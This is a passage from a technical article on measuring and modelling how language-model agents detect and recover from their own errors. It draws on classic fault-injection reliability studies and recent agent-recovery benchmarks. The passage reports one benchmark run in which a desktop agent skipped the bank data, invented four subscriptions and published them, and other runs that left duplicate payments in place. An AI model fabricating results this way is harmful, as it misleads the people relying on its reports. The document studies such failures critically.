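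A semi-Markov model is still easy to compute. *Reliability inference for semi-Markov models based on multiple trajectories* (Trevezas, Hamdaoui and Votsi, 2026) uses the standard method of including the time since the last transition in the state. "In error" becomes "in error for one step", "in error for two steps" and so on, and the result is an ordinary Markov chain with more states.

Estimating the model is harder because recorded runs have a limited length. Trevezas and colleagues show that the full mean time to failure cannot be determined from runs of a fixed length without assumptions about what happens later. A benchmark that stops after 100 steps cannot show whether an agent can repair an error that is 150 steps old. The half-life of 485 steps in the first table would also be an extrapolation from such a benchmark, since only about 13% of runs would have a permanent error by step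 100.

### Checking every T steps

Suppose a perfect check runs every T steps and leads to immediate repair. Averaging e^(−βd) over waits from 0 to T, which are all equally likely, gives

c = (1 − e^(−βT))/(βT)

With β = 0.05, coverage c is 0.79 at T = 10 and 0.43 at T = 40. With q = 0.03, the corresponding half-lives are 108 and 41 steps, compared with 23 steps for a run without checks. Even perfect checks do little good if they come too late. For short intervals, 1 − c is about βT/2, so halving the interval roughly doubles the half-life, to about 200 steps at T = 5.

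*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the interval between checks that minimises cost when the agent can always roll back to a correct state. The risk of lock-in, where an error becomes permanent, is a reason to check more often.

Coding agents seem to rarely check their work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined seven models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. After an editing turn, the agents ran a recognisable check in a later turn, before the next edit, only 6–14% of the time. If each edit counts as one step and a perfect check follows it with probability 0.1, coverage is 0.69 and the half-life is 74 steps. This is worse than a regular check every ten steps because random timing leaves some long gaps. Real checks also miss errors, although an agent may notice a mistake without running a recognisable check. Reminders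 may shorten the gaps. When the agents received one after an edit, they ran a check within two turns 58–72% of the time.

### Errors that no check can detect

Suppose only a fraction a of errors is detectable. If the system repairs a detectable error in time with probability c₀, overall coverage is ac₀. Even instant detection cannot bring the hazard below q(1 − a), so the half-life cannot exceed ln 2/(q(1 − a)).

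With q = 0.03 and a = 0.9, this limit is 231 steps. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.5 extends the half-life from 92 steps to 162. If every error were detectable, the same change would extend it from 139 steps to 485. Beyond this point, adding a second kind of check that finds some of the errors the first cannot detect may help more than speeding up the first.

The rule-based checks in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) caught 60–65% of agent failures, but 96% when they included a test of whether the agent had made every tool call the task required. If these percentages applied to individual errors, the longest possible half-life at q = 0.03 would be about 58 steps at 60% and 578 at 96%. However, they are percentages of failed runs, and a run can contain several errors.

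The limit also assumes that undetected errors never go away. *When to Intervene?* annotated 725 errors from which agents recovered without outside help, and in 172 of these the agent never visibly recognised the error. If undetectable errors disappeared by themselves as often as they became permanent, the lowest achievable hazard would halve.

### Assumptions to be tested

The model assumes a constant q, so mistakes are equally likely at every step of every task. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) made a similar assumption about failures, but measured task length by the time a human would need. Under that assumption, the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half of the time. Later analyses found that success fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard would imply, and Ord concluded that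 the hazard declines during a task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling average hazard across tasks cannot establish that the hazard falls within individual tasks, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 0.02 per step and half have 0.002. The average hazard among surviving runs falls from 0.011 at the start to under 0.005 after 100 steps, because most runs on the hard tasks have failed by then.

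Zhao also ran four preregistered experiments with two open models on a task whose steps could be checked individually. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, accuracy on the same first steps was lower every time. Much of this drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A value of q measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones, even at the first step.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task duration than independent errors predict, and infers that errors are positively correlated. Correlation alone is a doubtful explanation because, at the same average error rate, correlated errors cluster and leave more runs without any. With a per-step error rate of q = 0.03, about 5% of 100-step runs contain no errors if errors are independent, but about 37% do if errors always come in groups of three. An error rate that rises with task length,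 as in Zhao's experiments, would explain the decline better.

**Constant δ and β.** In *When to Intervene?*, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop, but the longest took 78. If the chance of resolving an error were the same at every step and the median were two steps, the chance that any of the 600 recoveries the study timed would take more than 30 steps would be only about 2%. So some errors must be much harder to repair than others, or the chance of repair must fall with time.

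Using an average δ for such a mixture overstates coverage. Suppose half of the errors have δ = 0.5 and half have δ = 0.02, with β = 0.05. True coverage is 0.62, but the average δ of 0.26 gives 0.88. With q = 0.03, the half-life is 61 steps instead of the predicted 185.

A plain Markov chain can fit the timing of successes well even when the next state depends on more than the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 15 sets of runs in which the next state depended on the previous two. A test based on success times accepted the plain Markov chain for all 15 sets, but a direct test for memory rejected it each time.

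The hazard formula assumes that errors open at the same time do not affect each other. At δ = 0.05, an error stays open for about 10 steps, during which 0.3 new errors arise on average. In 34 of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found a second, causally independent fault that contributed to the failure. In *When to Intervene?*, agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from only some, and 21% when they recovered from none. This fits the assumption that one permanent error can make a run fail. But agents that recovered from no errors still completed some tasks, so some unrepaired errors are harmless, and q should exclude them.

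The model combines detection and repair in δ, but an agent can notice an error and fail to fix it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a deviation was flagged in 29 of the 95 failed runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. *When to Intervene?* reports that, among desktop errors that agents visibly recognised and recovered from, 73% were resolved within two steps of recognition. Wang's sample contains only failed runs and the 73% figure covers only successful recoveries, so neither gives the probability that detection leads to repair.

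Some errors are beyond the agent's control. *Real-Time Detection and Repair* found that when a tool was broken, retrying returned the same bad result. In that case, detection could only end the run sooner, after 10 steps instead of 30 in one test.

Coverage also depends on whether the agent can retry a failed repair. Suppose a detector finds an open error with probability 0.5 at each step and half of the repairs succeed. If the agent can try again after each failure, δ is 0.25, coverage is 0.87 and the half-life is 177 steps with the same q and β. If the agent wrongly considers the error resolved after its first attempt, coverage is only 0.48 and the half-life is 44 steps.

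## Experiments: injecting faults into computers to measure coverage

The reliability models take the coverage factor c as an input, so it has to be measured. Waiting for natural faults takes too long. If a computer has a fault once in 10,000 hours and fails to recover from one fault in 1,000, its first uncovered fault arrives after more than 1,100 years on average. Testing a whole flight computer this way is even less practical. White notes in *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems* that demonstrating the one-in-a-billion target for a ten-hour flight, at an equally strict confidence level, would require 1,000 aircraft to fly continuously for 21,000 years.

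Fault injection removes most of the wait for natural faults, because an experimenter deliberately creates a fault and records whether and when the system detects it and recovers. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, note that injection alone cannot give the mean time between failures, because the experimenter decides how often faults occur. The rate of natural faults has to come from field data, and a model then combines it with the measured coverage.

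### Ways to inject a fault

The most common hardware method injects faults at the pins of a chip. A probe adds current to a pin, or a socket between the chip and its circuit board changes the signals. The experimenter controls the time and place of the fault precisely but cannot reach the inside of the chip. Heavy-ion radiation and electromagnetic fields can reach the inside and imitate natural causes of faults, but the timing and location of these faults are hard to control. FIST, a tool from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, places one of two processors under a radiation source in a vacuum chamber. The other processor is a reference, so a difference between their outputs reveals an error.

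Software injection needs no special equipment. It changes a program before it runs, or overwrites registers and memory while it runs. However, it can only reach parts of the machine that software can access, and the extra code may disturb the program under test. Hsueh and colleagues also warn that imitating permanent faults in software is slow or impossible, depending on the fault. Pattabiraman's group at the University of British Columbia has since developed DLAFI, a software method for injecting permanent faults into deep-learning accelerators, the chips that run neural networks.

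Simulation works before a machine exists, but the results depend on the designers' assumptions about it.

The injection method affects which error-detection mechanisms an experiment tests. Hsueh and colleagues describe a comparison on MARS, a distributed computer from the Technical University of Vienna. Faults injected at the pins were better at triggering error detection outside the processor, whereas radiation and electromagnetic interference were better at triggering software checks. Results also depend on which code the program runs. In tests with the fault-injection tool Ferrari, many faults in input/output routines and system libraries went undetected because programs rarely used those routines.

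### The Delta-4 experiments

Delta-4 was a European project to build a fault-tolerant computer from machines on a local network. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) reports fault-injection experiments on a prototype at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. The prototype had four nodes, each with a host computer and a network controller. If a controller detected an error in itself, it was supposed to take its node off the network before the error could spread. The controllers also ran a protocol that kept messages consistent across the nodes.

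The team injected faults into the controller of one node. Their tool, Messaline, forced signals to zero or one at the pins of 86 chips, on up to three pins at once. Most faults were intermittent, because the team considered these the most likely in practice, but some were transient or permanent. Meanwhile, the nodes exchanged two types of message traffic at varying intensities. The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or about ten weeks of continuous testing.

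In each experiment, they recorded whether the fault produced an error, whether the controller detected it, and whether the other three nodes continued to communicate correctly. They also measured the fault's dormancy, which is the time before it produced an error, and the detection latency that followed.

Current sensors showed that 93% of the faults produced errors. The team could leave the rest out of the coverage estimate, because a fault that produces no error does not test the recovery mechanism. This correction can be large. If 10% of injected faults produce errors and the system misses a tenth of those, coverage is 90%, but counting every injection would give 99%.

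Some errors went undetected while the other nodes carried on normally. Either some unobserved mechanism had removed the error, or it was still latent when the experiment ended. Arlat and colleagues note that a cautious analyst can count these cases as uncovered. In other cases, healthy nodes left the network along with the faulty one, and the team had to include these departures in their reliability model.

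The early results changed the design. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Experimental evaluation of the fault tolerance of an atomic multicast system*, concluded that the controller's self-checking was too limited and that the results justified a new version with duplicated circuits. The experiments also helped the developers debug the protocol. The 1993 paper gives these results for errors in the controller:

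| Controller and protocol version | Tolerated | One healthy node lost | Two lost | Three lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited self-checking, version 2 | 85.02% | 8.73% | 2.80% | 3.45% |
| Limited self-checking, version 2.3 | 90.32% | 7.79% | 1.05% | 0.84% |
| Duplicated circuits, version 2.5 | 99.55% | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

The last row comes from 4,019 errors, 18 of which the system failed to tolerate. Thirteen of these removed one healthy node and five removed all three. The 95% confidence interval for coverage is 99.34% to 99.70%. The new hardware probably accounts for most of the improvement over the second row, because partial tests of protocol version 2.5 on the old hardware showed no significant change from version 2.3.

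### When the experiment stops too early

An injection experiment can measure coverage as a function of time, C(t), the share of errors the system has handled by time t. C(t) rises towards a limit, which is the constant c in most reliability models. The limit is usually below 1 because the system never handles some errors.

Every experiment has to stop at some time T. An error still undetected at T might have been detected a second later, or might never have been detected. Counting all such errors as uncovered gives an estimate of c that is, if anything, too low.

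The mean latency is harder to estimate. Suppose the system detects 900 of 1,000 errors, after two seconds on average, and the other 100 are still undetected when the experiment stops at 300 seconds. If the analyst assigns 300 seconds to each undetected error, the mean rises from two seconds to about 32. A standard formula for exponential waiting times divides the total observation time by the number of detections, which gives about 35 seconds, but it assumes that the system would eventually detect every error. Arlat and colleagues use the mean of the observed latencies, which they acknowledge is optimistic. That mean can reasonably describe the errors that the system detects, but it should always be reported with the proportion of errors that went undetected.

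For fast hardware, that share usually matters more. If interfering faults arrive once in 10,000 hours and handling takes a minute, near-coincident faults reduce coverage by about 0.0000017. The measured shortfall in Delta-4's best version is 0.0045, more than 2,000 times as large. Arlat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a model of a duplicated computer for French railway signalling, and advise experimenters to concentrate on the limit of C(t).

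### From measured coverage to system reliability

The team put the Delta-4 results into a Markov model of a four-node network with repair. The network fails when more than two nodes are out of service. The team assumed that 90% of node failures occur in the host computers and 10% in the controllers. They also assumed that voting handles every host failure, so only controller failures can spread to healthy nodes.

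If repair is fast, almost all network failures come from a single uncovered controller error. Let u be the share of controller errors that bring down the network. The network then fails at a rate of about

4 × 0.1 × u

times the failure rate of one node. The factor of 4 is the number of nodes, and 0.1 is the share of failures that start in a controller.

Arlat and colleagues calculated an optimistic and a pessimistic value of u. In the optimistic case, the network survives the loss of the faulty node and one healthy node, so u includes only the errors that removed two or three healthy nodes. This makes u about 0.0012, and the network lasts about 2,000 times as long as a single node (confidence limits 800 to 4,000). In the pessimistic case, losing any healthy node makes the network fail, so u is 0.0045 and the network lasts about 500 times as long as a single node (confidence limits 400 to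 800). The optimistic figure is less certain because it depends on only five observed events.

Even a 400-fold improvement is substantial, but these limits account only for sampling error in the controller experiments. They also assume perfect coverage of host failures. If one host failure in 1,000 brought down the network, the pessimistic estimate of the improvement would fall from about 560-fold, before rounding, to about 185-fold. Injecting more faults into the controllers could not reveal imperfect coverage of host failures.

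### How many injections are enough

If the probability of an uncovered fault is u, the chance of seeing none in n independent injections is (1 − u)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on u, which is about 3/n. To show that 1 − c is below 10⁻⁴, an experimenter therefore needs about 30,000 injections without an uncovered fault. Each uncovered fault raises the requirement:

| Uncovered faults observed | Injections needed to show 1 − c below 10⁻⁴ |
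|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

At five minutes each, 30,000 injections take about 15 weeks on one test system. Showing that 1 − c is below 10⁻⁶ would take more than 28 years. The injections also have to be independent samples. Injecting the same fault at the same moment in the same program normally gives the same result, so it adds almost no information about other faults.

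White designed an experiment for a flight computer with seven processors and 42 links between them. The experiment needs 257,442 injections to show a failure probability below one in a billion, at an equally strict confidence level. Most measure recovery times, with 10,000 for each of 22 types of recovery. White's upper bound needs only the mean of each recovery time, which keeps the number of quantities to measure manageable.

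The largest risk from mishandled faults is a third fault arriving when two permanent ones are already present, but only 22,322 injections test this case. The system has to mishandle fewer than one in 1,000 of these third faults. The target is easy to reach because this sequence of faults has a probability of only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight.

The experiment is feasible because White assumes that engineers have already proved, from the design, that the computer can tolerate any two faults. Without that proof, the experiment would also have to establish coverage of the first fault. At White's failure rates, about one flight in 21 has a fault, so the probability of not covering that fault, 1 − c, would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Even at 95% confidence, showing this would take about 140 million injections. For extremely reliable systems, injection can therefore support but not replace an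 argument from the design.

In *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation* (1997), Smith, Johnson and colleagues reduce the number of injections by expanding each one into a set of equivalent faults. For example, if a program stores a value and does not read it until a second later, flipping a given bit of that value at any time in that second has the same effect, so one injection can represent all of those faults.

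### Weighting faults by how often they occur

Each possible fault has a location, a time and a type, and its effect also depends on what the program is doing. Experimenters can test only a sample of these combinations. In *Estimation of coverage probabilities for dependability validation of fault-tolerant computing systems*, Constantinescu (1994) sampled the system's inputs, the injection times and the fault locations in three stages.

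A simple average of the results is correct only if the injected faults match the mix of faults that occur in operation. Stratified sampling avoids this requirement by dividing the faults into classes, measuring coverage in each, and weighting the results by how often each class occurs. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, by Powell, Cukier and Arlat, studies this method for systems with high coverage.

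Suppose an experimenter injects 1,000 faults into each of three parts of a computer:

| Part | Uncovered faults per 1,000 | Share of faults in use |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 | 80% |
| Processor | 30 | 15% |
| Network interface | 100 | 5% |

With every fault counted equally, 132 of 3,000 are uncovered, so c appears to be 0.956. The weighted value of 1 − c is 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.15 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.0111, so c is about 0.989. The unweighted calculation overstates 1 − c by a factor of about four.

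Stratification also makes the estimate more precise in this example. With 3,000 injections, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points. Simple random sampling from the mix of faults that occur in use would need about 5,100 injections to match it. White instead injects faults in proportion to their rates, which makes later weighting unnecessary but can leave rare classes almost untested. In White's flight computer, more than 98% of the permanent faults would go into the links.

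The weights may be uncertain. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, recommends weighting by class whenever the frequencies are known, and describes equal weights as generally conservative when the frequencies are unknown. But equal weights are conservative only if the common faults are well covered. If the network interface in the example caused 40% of faults, and the memory and processor 30% each, the true value of 1 − c would be 0.050, so the simple average of 0.044 would be too optimistic.

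When coverage is high, the usual formula based on the normal distribution can understate uncertainty. If 1,000 memory injections revealed no uncovered faults, the formula would give zero uncertainty for memory, even though the true share of uncovered faults could be as high as 0.3%. With memory weighted at 80%, that share would add 0.0024 to 1 − c. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) considers confidence regions and Bayesian estimates for stratified experiments. *Estimation of time-dependent coverage* provides worst-case confidence limits for models that also include latency.

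### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

A large sample does not help if the injected faults behave differently from natural ones. For example, forcing a signal at a pin may not reproduce a defect inside the chip. Arlat and Crouzet (2003) argue that experimenters should compare the errors that faults produce instead of the faults. If a software bit flip and a particle strike leave the same wrong value in the same register, the recovery mechanism has to handle the same error.

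This reply makes the question easier to test, but the mix of injected errors still has to be right. Schirmeier and Breddemann (2019), in *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison*, found that injections into detailed and simplified machine models gave very different rates of silent data corruption. But on simple processors, the simplified model was good enough to identify the more resilient version of a program. A method can therefore identify the better of two designs and still give the wrong value of c for both.

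Popov and Strigini consider radiation the clearest case in which the results should carry over to normal use. Increasing the intensity while keeping the same types of radiation and the same spatial distribution makes faults more frequent but should not change their mix. The main exception is that a second fault may arrive before the system has handled the first, which would rarely happen in normal use. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the interval between faults with the recovery time.

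### Faults in the recovery hardware

The recovery hardware can also fail. Amer and McCluskey (1987), in *Calculation of Coverage Parameter*, criticised reliability programs for not explicitly including these faults, and used a simple example to show how to add them to the fault-handling model in CARE III.

An injection experiment can have the same gap if every test begins with a working recovery mechanism. Suppose the switch that activates a spare fails once in a million hours, and technicians test it every 1,000 hours. A broken switch goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so the switch is broken about 0.05% of the time. Even if the system recovers from every injected fault, its coverage in use cannot exceed about 0.9995. In the two-unit example with one-hour repairs, this alone would reduce the mean life from about 5,700 years to about 950.

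Experimenters can address this by injecting faults first into the recovery hardware and then into the working unit. Or they can measure the two risks separately and combine them in a model, as Amer and McCluskey did. The second approach needs fewer tests but can miss interactions between the faults.

### Why design faults are harder

Design faults, such as software bugs, are a more serious problem. An experimenter can often reproduce the physical process that flips a bit, but can't sample from the bugs left in a finished program, because those are the ones its developers failed to find.

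An injection experiment adds artificial bugs to a program and measures how many of the resulting failures the program's checks catch. Popov and Strigini object that this measures coverage for altered programs, and that the probability of catching an artificial bug may be unrelated to the probability of catching a real one. Suppose program A's checks catch 95% of the failures from artificial bugs and program B's catch 90%. If the real bugs in A mostly produce plausible wrong answers, while those in B cause crashes, B may have much better coverage in use, so the experiment can even rank the two programs wrongly. Injecting common types of bug does not solve this, because a list of common types is not a random sample of the bugs in a particular program.

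They still consider injection useful for finding defects in recovery mechanisms, as it was in Delta-4. It can also set a minimum standard, since a program that cannot handle a basic set of artificial bugs probably has poor defences. They want researchers to justify using the results as predictions by comparing coverage estimates from injection with measurements from real operation. Such comparisons could show that the method is accurate for some classes of system, even though its assumptions are not strictly true.

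A language-model agent's mistakes are in this respect more like design faults than bit flips. An agent that misunderstands a request may interpret later evidence through the same misunderstanding, but might easily notice an unrelated error that an experimenter inserted. Replaying errors that desktop agents made naturally reduces this problem, although the choice of errors still affects the measured recovery rate.

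## Experiments: handing agents an error after a delay

Recorded runs are poor evidence of how much delay harms recovery, because the errors that last longest may be the hardest to fix. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares runs on the same task with similar progress. Agents that returned to a correct path within three decisions of their first deviation succeeded 26% of the time, while the rest succeeded 13% of the time. Either the delay or the difficulty of the errors could explain this gap, and an experiment can separate the two by giving an agent the same error after different delays.

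Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, ran such an experiment, OS-RecoveryEval, with agents that operate a desktop computer. Six models each attempted 184 long tasks three times on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, such as a bank, email and a calendar. When a model failed all three attempts at a task, the team kept its best-scoring run, which gave 619 failures. Ten graduate students then located the root error in each run, defined as the earliest action that spoiled the task and the agent never undid. They also repaired unrelated earlier mistakes so that each run contained only one error.

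The team replayed each run to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root error, then let the same model continue with the recorded history presented as its own. This gave 2,250 starting states. A run counts as a recovery only if it meets every requirement of the task.

In one failed run, the agent had to list the recurring charges from a bank account in a memo and then post about them on a professional network. At step 14 it left the bank's site without opening any of the seven automatic payments. It later invented four subscriptions, saved them in the memo, and published them 50 steps after the root error. Across the restored runs, agents remarked on a problem in the earlier steps only 20–38% of the time, depending on the model.

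### Recovery at each delay

| Steps after the error | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Kimi-K3 | EvoCUA-32B | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4% (15/51) | 25.9% (7/27) | 16.9% (10/59) | 7.4% (11/149) | 7.8% (48/619) |
| 5 | 25.8% (8/31) | 25.0% (4/16) | 12.8% (5/39) | 5.6% (7/126) | 5.0% (24/483) |
| 10 | 21.7% (5/23) | 21.4% (3/14) | 10.3% (3/29) | 4.6% (5/108) | 4.0% (16/401) |
| 15 | 18.8% (3/16) | 14.3% (1/7) | 9.1% (2/22) | 3.3% (3/92) | 2.8% (9/320) |
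| 20 | 18.2% (2/11) | 0% (0/3) | 6.3% (1/16) | 2.6% (2/77) | 2.0% (5/247) |
| 25 | 0% (0/7) | 0% (0/2) | 0% (0/10) | 0% (0/61) | 0% (0/180) |

The other two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B, recovered from 5 of 333 errors with a delay of zero steps and from none with longer delays. All these recovery rates are far below the 52% that *When to Intervene?* found in ordinary runs, partly because OS-RecoveryEval includes only errors that the agent had already failed to recover from once.

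The strongest models had too few runs for each curve to be read closely. GPT 5.5's last three figures are one recovery in seven runs, none in three and none in two. Even if Claude Opus 4.8 still had a 29.4% recovery rate at 25 steps, there would be about a 9% chance of no recoveries in its seven runs. The three strongest models together give firmer evidence that recovery rates fell. If each had kept its zero-step recovery rate, the chance of no recoveries in their 19 runs at 25 steps would be under 1%.

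The mix of runs also changes with the delay, because Hu and colleagues left out a delay if the run ended too soon or the error had become explicit by then. The three strongest models therefore supply 22% of the states at zero steps but only 11% at 25. This change accounts for a minority of the decline in overall recovery, which fell from 7.8% to zero. If every model had kept its rate from zero steps, overall recovery would have fallen only to 5.8%.

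The effect of delay could also be exaggerated if fewer easy errors remain at longer delays. The easiest errors were execution slips, such as a misplaced click. At zero steps, agents recovered from 33 of 118 execution slips but only 15 of the 501 other errors. However, execution slips make up about 18% of the states at longer delays, compared with 19% at zero steps, so this change cannot explain much of the decline in recovery. The errors that stay hidden longest may still be harder in other ways.

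Each state had only one attempt, and a language model judged the result. In a check of 245 runs, the judge and human reviewers each passed 29, but only 22 runs passed both. The overall recovery rate may therefore be about right even though individual recoveries are uncertain. The paper is also inconsistent about whether agents had 100 or 200 steps to recover.

### The 20-screenshot memory

Screenshots take up a lot of a model's context, so every agent in the experiment kept only the latest 20. At a delay of 15 steps or less, the agent can still see the screen where it made the mistake. At 20 steps, that screenshot is at the edge of the 20 it keeps, and at 25 it is gone. The agent can then find the evidence only by reopening the application where the error began.

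Hu and colleagues attribute much of the final drop to this loss. Their best evidence is the comparison between 20 and 25 steps, because 180 runs appear at both delays. But only five of all 247 runs at 20 steps recovered, and the paper does not report how many of those five were among the matched 180. If recovery had kept falling at the same rate as between 15 and 20 steps, 180 runs would produce no recoveries about 7% of the time. The data therefore fit a sudden collapse but do not rule out a gradual decline.

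The delays also don't cleanly separate agents that can see the crucial screenshot from agents that can't. An agent that takes over after 15 steps loses the screenshot about five steps later, possibly before it has started looking for an error. Giving agents a longer memory at the same delay would separate the effect of memory from the effect of accumulated damage.

Recovery declines even when the evidence is still visible. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, used delays of up to five steps, with 1,216 test cases from desktop agents' own mistakes and three runs of each. The results include two models that the team trained to recover, RoTS-7B and RoTS-32B:

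| Model | 0 steps | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |

The first column is ambiguous because Bu and colleagues describe a delay of zero as including the root error in one place and as a correct history only in another. If the second description is right, the drop from zero to one step includes the effect of making the error. Between one step and five, the chance of recovery fell with each step by about 9% for GPT 5.1 and 6% for RoTS-32B, relative to the step before. For EvoCUA-32B, it fell by about 5% per step over the first 20 steps of OS-RecoveryEval. The 50-step limit in the earlier experiment included the replayed history, so longer delays also left slightly fewer steps for the repair.

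### Detecting, locating and repairing

An agent can fail to recover because it doesn't notice the error, doesn't find its source, or doesn't manage to repair it. To tell these apart, Hu and colleagues ran every state three times with different amounts of help. Without help, agents recovered from 102 of the 2,250 states. When the instructions mentioned that an earlier step contained an error, they recovered from 145. When the instructions also gave the step, the application and the type of error, they recovered from 226, or about 10%.

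For the three strongest models, the figures are 69, 93 and 141 of 383 states. Their coverage is therefore the product of three factors, for detecting the error (69/93 = 0.74), locating it (93/141 = 0.66), and repairing it and finishing the task (141/383 = 0.37). The product is their unaided recovery rate, 18%. If the factors are independent, perfect detection alone would raise that rate to 24%, and perfect repair alone to 49%. The 49% figure is probably too high, since errors that are hard to repair may also be hard to find.

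Agents needed different help for different types of error. With a delay of zero steps, telling them that an error existed added 15 recoveries, 13 of them from perception errors such as misreading a page. Also telling them where the error was added another 23, 19 of them from planning errors. No agent recovered from a planning error unaided, presumably because a bad plan can produce a series of screens that all look normal.

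In 1,539 of the states, the error had already spread to another application. Without help, agents returned to the application where it began in 33% of the runs from these states, and worked on its later effects in the rest. The notice raised the share of runs in which they returned to 39%, and the location raised it to 93%. But with any amount of help, agents recovered in only about one in ten of the runs in which they returned.

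The published counts also allow a rough comparison by delay for the three strongest models:

| Help | Recovery at 0 steps | Recovery at 5–25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 15% |
| Told that an error exists | 30% | 21% |
| Told where it is | 42% | 34% |

The last row is the closest measurement of r(d), the chance of recovery when detection comes d steps late, because these agents do not have to find the error themselves. It falls by about half as much, proportionally, as the first row, which suggests that delay makes errors harder both to find and to repair. With 137 states at zero steps and 246 at longer delays, the decline in the last row could be due to chance.

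In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) found that telling agents where an error was helped much less than giving them a plan for repairing it. They gave 129 natural errors to 12 models that work through software tools, such as a phone company's customer database. Out of about 1,440 runs in each condition, agents corrected the error in 28 without help, 33 when told that an error existed, 33 when told where it was, and 151 when given a repair plan.

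Weaker models may explain part of the difference. The strongest model in *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol, benefited from each level of help. On customer-service tasks it corrected 24% of errors unaided, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan. Most of the other models corrected almost nothing without a plan.

Some errors are also impossible to repair. Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a repair for 57 errors, proved that none existed for 15, and could not settle the other 57. No agent corrected any of the 15. OS-RecoveryEval does not separate out impossible repairs, so an unknown number of its failures were unavoidable for any agent.

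Dokme and colleagues also checked, at successive steps of 30 recorded runs, whether a repair was still possible. In nine runs, they could identify the step at which repair became impossible, and each time it was the erroneous action itself. In 14 others, the error was still repairable at the end of the run. These results resemble the earlier example in which half of the errors become irreparable immediately. They also suggest that agents may get worse at repairing an error even while it remains repairable, although the runs come from a single benchmark.

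### Repairing the error and finishing the task

A failure in these experiments can reflect general incompetence rather than an inability to recover, since the agent usually has to finish the task as well as repair the error. This is especially likely in OS-RecoveryEval because it uses only tasks that the model had failed three times. OS-RecoveryEval also has no comparison runs that start just before the error.

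*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well agents that operate a phone do when they start just before or just after another agent's first error. In the larger set of 312 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 62% of tasks from before the error and 58% from after it. Across models, starting one step earlier raised success by about 9 percentage points for errors in the first three steps of a run, and by about 3 points for errors after at least seven steps. In these tasks, most failures after an error would therefore probably have happened without it.

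Lim and colleagues also found that the software around a model affects its success after an error. Starting just after the error, Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 40% of tasks by itself and 67% within MobileRun, a framework that reassesses the situation and replans. But MobileRun also raised the model's clean-start success rate from 46% to 80%, so recovery did not improve relative to that baseline.

An agent can finish its task without repairing the error. In one part of *SecondChance*, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. In another part, agents undid their own repairs in 13 of 84 runs with a repair plan.

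Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models continued from failed command-line runs by a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. Their average score was 11.2%, compared with 26.3% from a clean start. The inherited mistakes account for only part of this gap, because the tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed were probably harder than average. GPT-5 ranked first on recovery despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first to third. The accompanying paper, *Recovery-Bench*, concludes that resilience to a corrupted history is a separate measure of performance.

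Letta also varied how much of the failed run the new agent could see. Agents did best when they received only the altered files and worst when they also received the full list of previous actions. This seems to conflict with the explanation that agents in OS-RecoveryEval failed because they lost old screenshots. Both could be true, since a history contains the evidence of a mistake as well as the reasoning that led to it. Agents may therefore benefit less from a longer memory than from one that keeps the evidence without the mistaken conclusions.

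Returning to an earlier state can avoid some of these problems. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) took desktop tasks that an agent had failed and compared restarting them with resuming from an intermediate step. Resuming led to more successes for the same small number of retries. A second test deliberately disrupted successful runs. Agents rarely restored the earlier state on their own, but their success rate rose more than tenfold when they were given an explicit recovery procedure and a target state.

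### Training agents to recover

Most training data for desktop agents consists of successful runs, which contain few examples of recovery. Hu and colleagues built a set of 8,577 recoveries with a method called ReRail. It joins short tasks into longer ones, so that a result from one application becomes an input to the next and a mistake can spread unnoticed. The six models attempted these tasks, and the team restored the failed runs at the same six delays. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then tried to recover with increasingly detailed hints, and a stronger model took over if it failed. The team removed the hints from the successful recoveries and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the result.

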